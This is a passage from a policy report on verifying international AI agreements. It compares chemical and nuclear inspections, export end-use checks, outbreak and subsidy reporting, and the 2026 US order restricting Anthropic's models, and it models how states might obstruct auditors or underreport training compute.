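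Governments have other reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. A request may reveal how a government learned about a site. The accused state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them inside, which may be long enough to move small quantities of chemicals. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can call the result proof of innocence, and it can demand an inspection in return. Members have preferred less hostile procedures, such as written questions or requests for technical help. Britain requested technical help in 2018, when it asked the OPCW to confirm which nerve agent had poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury. Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, but nobody has tested how they would work against a state that resists.

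The 1998 law that put the Convention into effect in the United States limits inspections in two ways. It lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, and a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. A president who used the first provision to refuse a challenge inspection would therefore put the United States in breach of the Convention.

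The rule on samples weakens the inspections in a less obvious way. The OPCW sends samples that need further analysis to at least two laboratories it has approved, and other members can trust the results partly because the inspected country does not control the analysis. Some American laboratories have OPCW approval, but if the United States came under suspicion, other members would have to rely on one of those laboratories' findings that a sample was clean.

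Arms-control specialists warned that other states would copy these provisions. India reportedly restricted the export of samples too, but it is unclear how many others followed, and the refusal power does not seem to have spread widely. Nobody has asked for a challenge inspection, so no state has had to show whether it would use such a power. The American provisions are easier to deal with than an informal condition, because other members can read them, object to them and consider them when deciding how far to trust an American inspection.

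Syria's use of visas came closer to the obstruction in the power-permit case. From 2021 it refused a visa to the lead technical expert of the OPCW team trying to resolve gaps in its declaration, and full consultations in Damascus stalled for more than a year. Syria remained in the treaty and did not expel the OPCW. The Convention requires members to issue visas to inspectors they have accepted, and it does not let a state remove someone from an inspection team after being notified of the visit. But the Syrian consultations were not a challenge inspection, and the OPCW had no quick way to force Syria to admit one expert.

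### Nuclear inspectors in Iran

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for its nuclear material. Inspectors weigh and sample uranium and compare the results with Iran's records. They also rely on cameras and seals to show what happened between visits.

Iran reduced this access in stages. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions. In February 2021, with those sanctions still in place, Iran stopped applying an additional agreement that had allowed wider inspections. Under a temporary arrangement with the IAEA, cameras would keep recording for three months, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only if the United States lifted the sanctions. The parties extended the arrangement by a month, and after it expired they agreed to restore part of it. In June 2022 the IAEA's board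 criticised Iran, and Iran removed 27 cameras. The agency later said it could no longer establish how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had made.

Iran publicly announced what it wanted in exchange for the recordings, so this was not an informal condition. The temporary arrangement was better than losing the cameras at once, but it let Iran, the state under inspection, keep the recordings. When the arrangement failed, the IAEA had neither the recordings nor any way to observe what had already happened at the sites.

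In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced IAEA inspectors, saying that it was responding to political pressure from Western governments. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that this removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, including enrichment experts, but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. A state can object to an inspector at any time, even after accepting that person, and the agency must then propose someone else. This protects states from inspectors they suspect of spying. The IAEA's board can consider repeated refusals that impede inspections, but by then a state may have done considerable damage by rejecting the people who know its facilities best.

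In 2025 Iran began to refuse inspections openly. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the attacks later that month, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on steps to resume inspections. Iran abandoned that agreement after European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions and the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran in November.

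Associated Press journalist Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* that, by June 2026, inspectors had gone a year without seeing Iran's bombed sites. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. According to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, the IAEA could no longer say anything about the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

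The IAEA's board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand full information and access from Iran. The resolution regretted Iran's "continued failure to remedy its non-compliance" (Cakirtekin, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks*). Russia and China voted against it, and the text did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran had answered earlier resolutions by expanding its nuclear work or reducing cooperation further. Everyone knew that Iran was keeping the inspectors out, but the members could not agree on a penalty that would change its policy.

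The dispute had not eased by September 2026, when *Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime* (2026), from Iран's state-owned Press TV, reported that Tehran blamed the standoff on U.S. and Israeli attacks. The war did stop inspections at the bombed sites, and a damaged nuclear plant may be dangerous to enter. But the attacks cannot explain why Iran removed cameras in 2022 or rejected inspectors in 2023.

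### Visits to buyers of American technology

The United States restricts exports of many advanced products, including the most powerful AI chips. US officials sometimes visit a foreign buyer to see whether a product is where the buyer said it would be and whether the buyer is using it as promised. The Commerce Department calls these visits end-use checks and may carry one out before granting an export licence or after the product arrives.

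China agreed to a procedure for the visits in 2004. American officials must ask China's commerce ministry to arrange each visit, and the ministry takes part in it. The ministry can therefore prevent a check by not setting a date. The checks largely stopped for about two years after the pandemic began. China cited its pandemic restrictions, which were among the strictest in the world, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of the delay was deliberate.

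On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department adopted a policy that made this question less important. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days after the request, the department starts moving the buyer onto its Unverified List. American exporters must meet extra requirements before selling to companies on that list. After another 60 days without a check, the department starts moving the buyer onto the Entity List. Exporters then need a licence to sell to it, which the department often refuses. A rule issued the same day made a foreign government's sustained lack of cooperation a ground for listing a company.

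The department had put 31 Chinese companies on the Unverified List that day, and by mid-December it had removed about two dozen of them after successful checks. The threat of the Entity List seems to explain why the visits resumed better than easier travel does, because most of the checks probably took place before China lifted its main pandemic restrictions on 7 December. A diplomatic thaw after the two presidents met in November may also have helped. Russia did not allow similar checks, and several Russian companies went onto the Entity List.

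Under this policy the American side does not have to work out why a visit is late. That helps when a ministry uses scheduling problems to hide a political decision. But the policy can also punish a company that has nothing to hide and has asked its government to allow the visit. An honest but overworked ministry could cause the same result in 120 days. In the earlier model, the policy raises both the expected loss from obstruction and the risk of a wrongful finding.

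The threat also depends on whether Washington will carry it out. Mondaq's *Trump's China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce* cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the Commerce Department had delayed adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List. It does not connect those companies with missed checks. But if the United States postpones listings to protect a trade truce, Chinese officials have less reason to worry about a late check. There is little recent public information about how quickly China now arranges the checks, so the evidence that they worked in late 2022 is stronger than the evidence of how well they work four years later.

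### What an AI auditor would need

Baker and colleagues divide the work of checking an AI agreement into four tasks. Auditors would need to confirm that a developer trained its declared models as it reported, check that those models have the required properties, account for the computing done in known data centres, and look for hidden data centres. The older inspections offer a rough precedent for each task.

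| Task for an AI auditor | Closest precedent | What inspectors needed there | What the AI auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a reported training run | Chinese audit firms | Complete work papers, interviews and a free choice of audits | Training logs, code, data records, interviews with engineers and a free choice of runs |
| Test the model | Chemical samples | A sample and a laboratory that other states trust | Access to the weights and a computer that neither the developer nor the host state controls |
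| Account for a known data centre | Nuclear safeguards in Iran | Unbroken camera records and experienced inspectors | Unbroken records of what the chips were doing |
| Find hidden computing | Challenge inspections and end-use checks | Quick entry to undeclared sites, and proof of where equipment went | Quick entry, chip serial numbers and sales records |

The work-paper inspections are the most encouraging precedent, but they depend on a record-keeping rule that may not apply to AI developers. US law requires auditors to keep their work papers for seven years, so the PCAOB can examine an audit long after it ended. If a developer is allowed to delete its training logs after a few weeks, an auditor who arrives three months late may find nothing to inspect, even with full access rights.

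Gaps in the record would also do more damage than they did in Iran. If Iran admits inspectors again, they can weigh whatever uranium they find and try to work out what is missing. Chips do not retain a record of earlier calculations unless somebody saves one. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and its monitoring equipment fails for 30 days. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, they can perform

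C = 10,000 × (30 × 86,400) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is just over the EU's main threshold, so the operator could complete a reportable training run during the gap. It could complete four such runs in the 120 days before the Commerce Department starts moving a company onto the Entity List.

A sample from a chemical plant is seldom worth stealing, but a copy of a model's weights is the developer's whole product. A rule like the American ban on exporting samples might therefore be sensible for AI, since it would keep the weights on the developer's own premises. But if the rule kept a foreign developer's weights in a local company's building, it would help a host state that wants the technology.

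A host state could also do more harm by rejecting individual inspectors in AI than in nuclear or chemical inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also point out that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 mostly still work. So an AI inspectorate would probably have only a few people who understood the newest models, and if a government objected to three of them, the rest might be unable to do the audit.

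Who employs the inspectors also matters. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined a database of 33 arms-control treaties, in which 95% of bilateral treaties had the parties inspect each other, while almost half of multilateral treaties used an international body. The researchers expect states to find it harder to dismiss an international body's findings as political, though Iran has still dismissed the IAEA's findings. Under a treaty between only the United States and China, the auditors inspecting each country would probably work for the government of its main rival in AI, so each country would have some reason to suspect them of spying.

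The American threats worked on China because the United States controlled access to investors or technology that Chinese companies wanted. A Chinese AI developer that still needs American chips might press its government to admit auditors for the same reason. A developer with enough domestic chips and investors would have much less reason to do so. China would have even less leverage over an American company that trains its models in Texas and sells nothing in China, and the US government could keep Chinese auditors out without that company losing any business.

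## Do states report honestly when reporting costs them?

A government can undermine an agreement on training compute by filing its declaration months late, wording it vaguely, or filing nothing and blaming a shortage of staff. Governments already do all of this under the International Health Regulations, which require them to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks, and under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which require them to list the subsidies they pay. In both systems, an honest report can hurt the country that makes it, and there is no formal penalty for failing to report.

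### Outbreaks and travel bans

The health rules rest on a bargain that began with the first international sanitary conference in 1851, as *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* explains. States report disease early, and in return other states limit disruption to trade and travel. The current Regulations, adopted in 2005, cover any event that might become an international emergency. A government has 48 hours to assess such an event and another 24 to report it.

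India met its duty to report outbreaks in 1994, when hospitals in the city of Surat admitted patients who seemed to have pneumonic plague. Officials declared an outbreak without waiting a week for laboratory results. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, by Cash and Narasimhan, describes how countries across Asia and the eastern Mediterranean stopped flights, several stopped importing Indian food, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods, although WHO had asked for no restrictions. Most estimates put India's losses above $2 billion. An Indian institute later reported that no case met WHO's laboratory standard for plague. Peru and Vietnam had more confirmed cases in 1993 and 1994, and nobody restricted their trade or travel. Television footage of masked crowds fleeing Surat would have kept some tourists away whatever governments did, but the import bans were government decisions.

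South Africa had a similar experience in November 2021, when its scientists, working with colleagues in Botswana, identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and shared the genetic data publicly. According to *Omicron*, a review of the discovery, Britain was the first to ban flights from the region. Many other countries followed, although WHO asked them to keep their borders open. *The End of the Beginning?* describes severe economic harm, especially to tourism, and adds that patients in southern Africa were often the last to get vaccines adapted to Omicron. Britain's ban did not keep the variant out, and Omicron was the dominant strain there by the time the government lifted the ban on 15 December. Dutch officials also found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, so the bans fell on the countries that had looked hardest for new variants.

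### Do the bans deter reporting?

The most detailed evidence concerns meningitis. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines whether 54 African countries reported any cases each year. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. Governments that reported meningitis risked drawing attention to their own pilgrims. Compared with the earlier trend, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting each year. In 1996 an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, and the trend reversed, with about 6% more countries reporting each year.

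Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, changed little. When Laxminarayan and his colleagues used measles as a control, the evidence for the fall in meningitis reports weakened, but the rise after 1996 remained clear. The vaccine programme also introduced a standard reporting method, which may explain part of the rise. They warn that a study like this can't prove causation.

They also found that the drop came mostly from countries that had previously reported few cases. Countries with a history of large epidemics kept reporting, probably because nobody would have believed a claim of no cases.

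Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) examined how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. It found that states delayed reports not only because they couldn't detect disease but also because they were unwilling to report it. The two causes are hard to separate, because a government that would rather not report an outbreak has little reason to pay for the laboratories that would detect it.

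However, *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found that official reports became more timely after states adopted the 2005 Regulations, though it warns that a sharp change in 2003 may have distorted the result. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* points out that WHO can now act on news reports and other unofficial sources, which makes hiding an outbreak less useful. South African scientists reported two more Omicron lineages in 2022, only months after the travel bans. Fear of restrictions seems to deter some reports, mostly when the government thinks it can get away with not reporting.

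### The 2025 amendments

Amendments to the Regulations took effect for most states in September 2025. They created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to appoint an authority to coordinate its work under the rules. A marked-up version from the Council of the EU shows that a state "should" now keep WHO informed of events that do not clearly require notification, rather than "may". A new committee will help states carry out the rules, but it can't penalise them.

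The amendments did much less to limit travel restrictions, the other half of the bargain. Article 43 still allows states to go beyond WHO's advice on travel if they can justify it, and WHO's director-general gained only a role in helping the states concerned talk to each other. Lee and Piper's *Latest revisions to the International Health Regulations* (2025) concludes that the revision of Article 43 failed to change the existing rules. Eleven states, including the United States and Canada, rejected the amendments, though seven of them said they only needed time for parliamentary approval.

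After the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda reported Ebola in 2026, the United States, Canada, the Bahamas, Jordan and Bahrain barred at least some travellers from the two countries, according to MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*. The Bahamas, Jordan and Bahrain had not rejected the amendments.

A promise not to punish honest outbreak reports with travel bans is hard to keep, because a ban can also protect the country that imposes it. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* estimated that without Canada's 2021 ban on flights from India, the Delta variant would have entered Canada about 1,100 times in five months, rather than 206.

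Vague reports are a separate problem. On 2 October 2026, WHO learned from the media that an employee of a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Russia, had died, and it asked the Russian authorities about her the next day. The authorities replied within four days of the news but did not identify the cause of death, according to Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting*. They may not have known it yet. But no international rule obliges Russia to disclose a laboratory accident if that was the cause, and WHO cannot penalize an uninformative answer.

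### Subsidies that nobody reports

WTO members must report their subsidies so that each member can see whether others' subsidies harm its industries. The 2025 reports were due on 30 June of that year. Sixteen months later, 73 members had filed and 93 (56%) had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The share that filed, including members that reported having no subsidies, has fallen from 77% for 1995 to 44% for 2025. Williams (2016) reported that 89 members had missed the 2015 deadline by a similar length of time.

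Members say the gaps arise because they lack capacity and have difficulty coordinating their own agencies. These are real problems for a small trade ministry that must collect figures from every department and region. The WTO's secretariat offers to help officials from poorer members find their subsidies and draft the reports, but only nine of the 33 members invited to its November 2026 session said they would come. Some may have had nobody to send, but others probably saw little reason to make the effort, since members face almost no penalty for failing to report and a full report would give trading partners a list of programmes to challenge.

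If a member fails to report a subsidy, another member can raise it with that government and, if the government still does not report it promptly, report it to the committee in a counter-notification. The United States did this in 2011 for nearly 200 Chinese programmes and about 50 Indian ones. The procedure works only for subsidies that an outsider can find, usually because the government has published them, and few members have the staff to search another country's records. A counter-notification carries no penalty, but it puts the subsidy on record and may embarrass the government that left it out.

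Lack of capacity would be a weaker excuse for failing to report large training runs. Few companies can train a model above 10^25 FLOP, so a ministry might need to contact only two or three of them. If the agreement also covered every large stock of chips, the work would be more like listing subsidies.

### What a compute declaration gives away

Suppose a country under American export controls truthfully declares a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP that took 90 days. A rival can estimate the number of chips by rearranging the hardware formula. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and averages 40% of it,

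N = (5 × 10^25) ÷ (90 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 16,000 chips.

If the controls should have kept such chips out of the country, the declaration is evidence that some got through, and the rival will probably look for the smugglers and tighten the rules. A declaration that gives a data centre's location would also help someone planning to spy on it or attack it. Competitors could use a figure filed before training begins, as the EU requires, to estimate how ambitious a company's next model is and when to expect it.

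In terms of the earlier obstruction model, g is the harm from an honest declaration minus any benefit, and the state hides the run if g is more than p × q × L. The numbers below are invented, and L is 50 in both cases.

| | Run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from tighter export controls | 20% chance of losing 40 = 8 | 50% chance of losing 40 = 20 |
| Harm from exposing the site | 2 | 2 |
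| Benefit of declaring | 3 | 3 |
| Gain from hiding the run (g) | 7 | 19 |
| Chance that others notice (p) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance that they can prove a breach (q) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Expected loss from hiding it | 1.5 | 24 |
| Better choice for the state | Hide it | Declare it |

The state has more to gain from hiding the larger run but declares it because 16,000 busy chips are hard to explain away. It hides the run just above the threshold because it can plausibly blame a slightly low estimate. The African countries that stopped reporting meningitis behaved similarly. If this pattern held for compute, declarations would be most complete for the runs that rivals would discover anyway. Insiders could make concealment riskier. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would protect people who reveal undeclared data centres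 or false declarations.

The comparison with outbreaks has limits. Training runs are easier to hide than epidemics, which usually become visible as they spread. Developers also choose the size of their runs and can legally stay below the reporting threshold, whereas outbreaks are mostly misfortunes. In that respect training runs are more like subsidies, and the low rate at which WTO members report their subsidies is a discouraging sign for compute reporting.

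### Honest mistakes near the threshold

An estimate can be low without anyone lying. Suppose a developer plans to run 10,000 identical chips for 28 days. At full speed they would perform 2.42 × 10^25 FLOP, but no large run reaches that speed. If the chips average 38% of their peak, the total is 9.2 × 10^24, which is below a reporting threshold of 10^25, so the developer has nothing to declare. If they average 45%, the total is 1.09 × 10^25 and the run must be declared. Before the run starts, an engineer could honestly defend either percentage.

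The EU's 30% tolerance also gives a dishonest developer room to underreport. A developer that always reports the lowest number it can defend in effect faces a threshold of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A single low estimate of training compute proves little, but a series of them might suggest deliberate underreporting. If auditors later compared ten estimates with the developers' logs and found all ten too low, the odds of that happening by chance would be about one in a thousand, assuming that honest errors were independent and equally likely in either direction. The errors might not be independent if the developers all used the same faulty software. A country with two or three reportable training runs a year could also understate their compute for several years before a pattern emerged.

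### Secrecy, limits on use and rewards

One proposed answer is to keep declarations confidential. Baker and colleagues would have companies privately report which large groups of chips they own and how they use them. They consider ownership less sensitive than use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes special hardware that could show a training run met agreed limits without revealing its exact size or test results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a cryptographic escrow that researchers designed for nuclear disarmament. A state hands over a complete, encrypted list of its sites, then unlocks the entries one by one as inspections proceed. It can't secretly change the list later, and it doesn't have to reveal everything before it trusts the other side.

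Confidentiality can keep declarations from competitors and the press, but the governments most likely to tighten export controls would be members of the agreement. If those governments can read the declarations, confidentiality does little for the state that files them. If only an international secretariat can read them, members have to trust the secretariat, and outsiders can't point out what is missing. Encrypting a declaration also doesn't make it accurate. Companies would probably file through their host state's ministry, where the official in the power-permit case works. Filing directly with an international body would bypass the ministry, but many governments would want to see the figures first.

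Negotiators could instead limit how members may use a declaration, for example by forbidding them to base export controls on it. The WTO's subsidy agreement has a mild version of this, under which reporting a subsidy does not prejudge whether it is legal, but more than half the members still have not reported. A government can't forget a declaration it has read, and if it later tightens its controls, it can attribute the decision to a satellite image or an informant. Even without changing a rule, officials could take longer over chip licences for the country that reported, and that country would have to prove that its declaration caused the delay. A strict limit on use would also be unwise if a declaration revealed a dangerous training run, because other states would have to act as if they didn't know about it.

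The meningitis study is the best evidence for rewarding reports. In October 2026, Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* proposed a fund that would pay countries fixed amounts soon after WHO declared an emergency, with larger payments for poorer countries and none for rich ones. Fixed amounts are attractive because they could be paid quickly, without first calculating the actual damage. But a country that reported early and contained its outbreak before it became an emergency would get nothing.

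Money would hardly persuade the states that host the largest AI developers to report honestly. Chips might, at least in countries that can't make enough of their own, if suppliers promised easier export licences for declared data centres. But while the meningitis vaccine helped to end the epidemic that a country had reported, more chips would let a country train even larger models, and a rival government may not accept that in return for a declaration. The supplier would also keep control of the licences. If it began to delay them whenever it wanted an unrelated concession, the reward for honest reporting would itself become an informal condition.

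## Is pressure outside the written rules already shaping AI oversight?

Officials in Washington and Beijing have already steered AI companies through phone calls, private letters and unpublished guidance, and developers limit what outside evaluators can examine. No worldwide agreement on compute or audits exists for this pressure to weaken, but if one had been in force, some of the pressure could have kept foreign auditors away from a model. The clearest example is an American order that carried criminal penalties.

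### Washington's letter to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The scheme is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

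Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. One week into that period, Anthropic released Fable 5, a less powerful version of its Mythos 5 model, with safeguards against use in hacking. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported that two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around the safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Senior officials, including Bessent, then spent about a day urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

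Late on 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and its account ran in The Straits Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. It could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

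| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary review scheme | Binds federal agencies, not developers |
| 11–12 June | Officials urge Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | None |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to both models | Enforceable, with criminal and civil penalties |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 | Changes the licence requirement |
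| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | None |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the requirement, and Lutnick lists promises by Anthropic | The withdrawal takes legal effect; the promises probably have none |

The letter of 12 June was private and applied to one company, but it was a written order rather than an informal condition. Export regulations allow the Commerce Department to tell a company individually that it needs a licence, and the department had sent similar "is informed" letters to Nvidia about chips for China. It would have been easy to prove that the demand existed and who had made it.

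The department's authority to make it is much less certain. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, said Lutnick relied on two powers, one allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the other covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using that power to restrict every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely, without handing over the technology or source code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

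The department's authority over access to AI models remains unsettled, as Reddie (2026) argued at the time in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order but dropped its case after the department withdrew the order, according to Sawicki (2026) in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated instead of suing.

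Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The company had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. More than 100 security experts and executives signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

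The administration did not explain its decision publicly, so its account comes mostly from anonymous officials. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the weakness (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Others told Axios that Anthropic had known users might bypass the safeguards and had released Fable 5 without waiting for a new government clearinghouse, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials also worried that a partner with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China.

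The officials had reason to worry about a model that could help hackers, particularly after a warning from one of Anthropic's investors. Their complaint about the clearinghouse is weaker. The executive order gave it the job of coordinating efforts to find and fix software flaws, not approving new models. Agencies also still had more than three weeks to set it up when Fable 5 came out.

The way the dispute ended looks more like an informal condition than the letter that began it does. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models". Four weeks earlier, the president's order had left such cooperation voluntary. Officials may have required these promises before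 lifting the controls, or Anthropic may have offered them, since it had cooperated before the launch and wanted a clearer process.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the pressure extended beyond one company. OpenAI received no publicly known order of this kind, but it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step while it and the government worked out a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

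The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. The White House still had not published it on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Outsiders therefore could not use the text to check whether officials were asking for more than developers had agreed to.

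Companies had also recently seen the Pentagon, in a separate dispute, designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it tried to limit how the government used its models. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon had been justified (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). A developer deciding whether to decline an official's request can't be confident that the courts would protect it.

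The United States had made no international promise on compute or audits, so it didn't break one in June. In terms of the earlier model of obstruction, p and q were both close to 1 because everyone could see the order and knew who had issued it, but L was zero.

The same power could seriously damage a treaty on outside audits. As worded, Lutnick's letter would have required a licence for European experts to examine Fable 5 for the EU's AI Office, and for the British institute to test it further. It is unclear whether the order interrupted any evaluation. A government that had promised to admit foreign auditors could use such a requirement to keep them out, citing national security. It could also lift the requirement after 18 days, as the Commerce Department did, long before a tribunal could hear the case.

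### American threats and the EU's delays

The United States has pressed the EU mostly in public. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November, after meeting EU trade ministers in Brussels, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to softer digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative named prominent European service companies, including the AI developer Mistral, and threatened fees or restrictions on foreign services. American law lets the government carry out such threats, for example through Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which it used against China.

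Most of the threats concerned taxes, social media and competition law. But the administration had also lobbied in 2025 against the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published anyway.

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, including the duty to report large training runs, and the Commission gained its power to fine those models' providers on 2 August 2026 as planned.

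American pressure may have contributed to the delay. Shortly before the Commission proposed it in November 2025, the Financial Times reported that EU officials had been discussing changes to the Act with the Trump administration. But late technical standards better explain which duties the EU postponed. Companies were supposed to be able to show that they met the high-risk rules by following European standards, and the bodies writing those standards missed their 2025 deadline. Without the standards, a manufacturer would have had to guess in August 2026 which tests its product needed to pass.

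European politicians and companies also wanted relief from EU technology rules for their own reasons. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, criticised the burden of these rules in a September 2024 report on competitiveness, two months before Trump's re-election. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

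American pressure was probably not the main cause of the delay. Most of the largest developers bound by the rules on general-purpose models are American, yet the EU left those rules alone. It instead delayed rules on high-risk systems, which also weigh on European manufacturers, banks and hospitals. American pressure may still have contributed, since American companies sell high-risk systems too, and the threat of tariffs may have made European governments quicker to accept a delay that many of them already wanted. But the EU changed the Act openly, through legislation. Whatever the reason for the delay, it did not weaken an international commitment, because the Act was the EU's own law and not a promise to another state.

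Pressure on enforcement would be harder to detect. The AI Office's safety unit is small, so if a case against an American developer stalls, the cause could be a shortage of staff or a fear of tariffs. The Commission would have good reason to blame the shortage either way. So far the threats have not stopped the Commission from acting. It made its first formal requests for information in late August and sent more in November. But these requests would probably provoke Washington less than a large fine or an order to withdraw a model.

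The best evidence would be a comparison of how the Commission treats different developers. If the Commission moved faster against a Chinese or European company than against an American one with similar failings, a lack of staff could not easily explain the difference. The comparison would require several cases, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

### Conditions on chips for China

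An American demand is also the clearest example so far of an informal condition on AI technology. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China, in return for export licences. He told reporters he had first asked Nvidia for 20%. No published rule required the payment, and later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had yet to issue one. Lawyers questioned whether the condition was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

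The president's own announcement, like the public boasts of Argentina's leaders, made this demand far easier to prove than one in a permit office.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department published its terms for exports of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China. Nvidia could send China at most half as many as it sold to American customers, and buyers had to show that they had adequate security and would not use the chips for military purposes. The government also imposed a 25% tariff on such chips passing through the United States on their way to China. These terms were strict but public, so they were not an informal condition.

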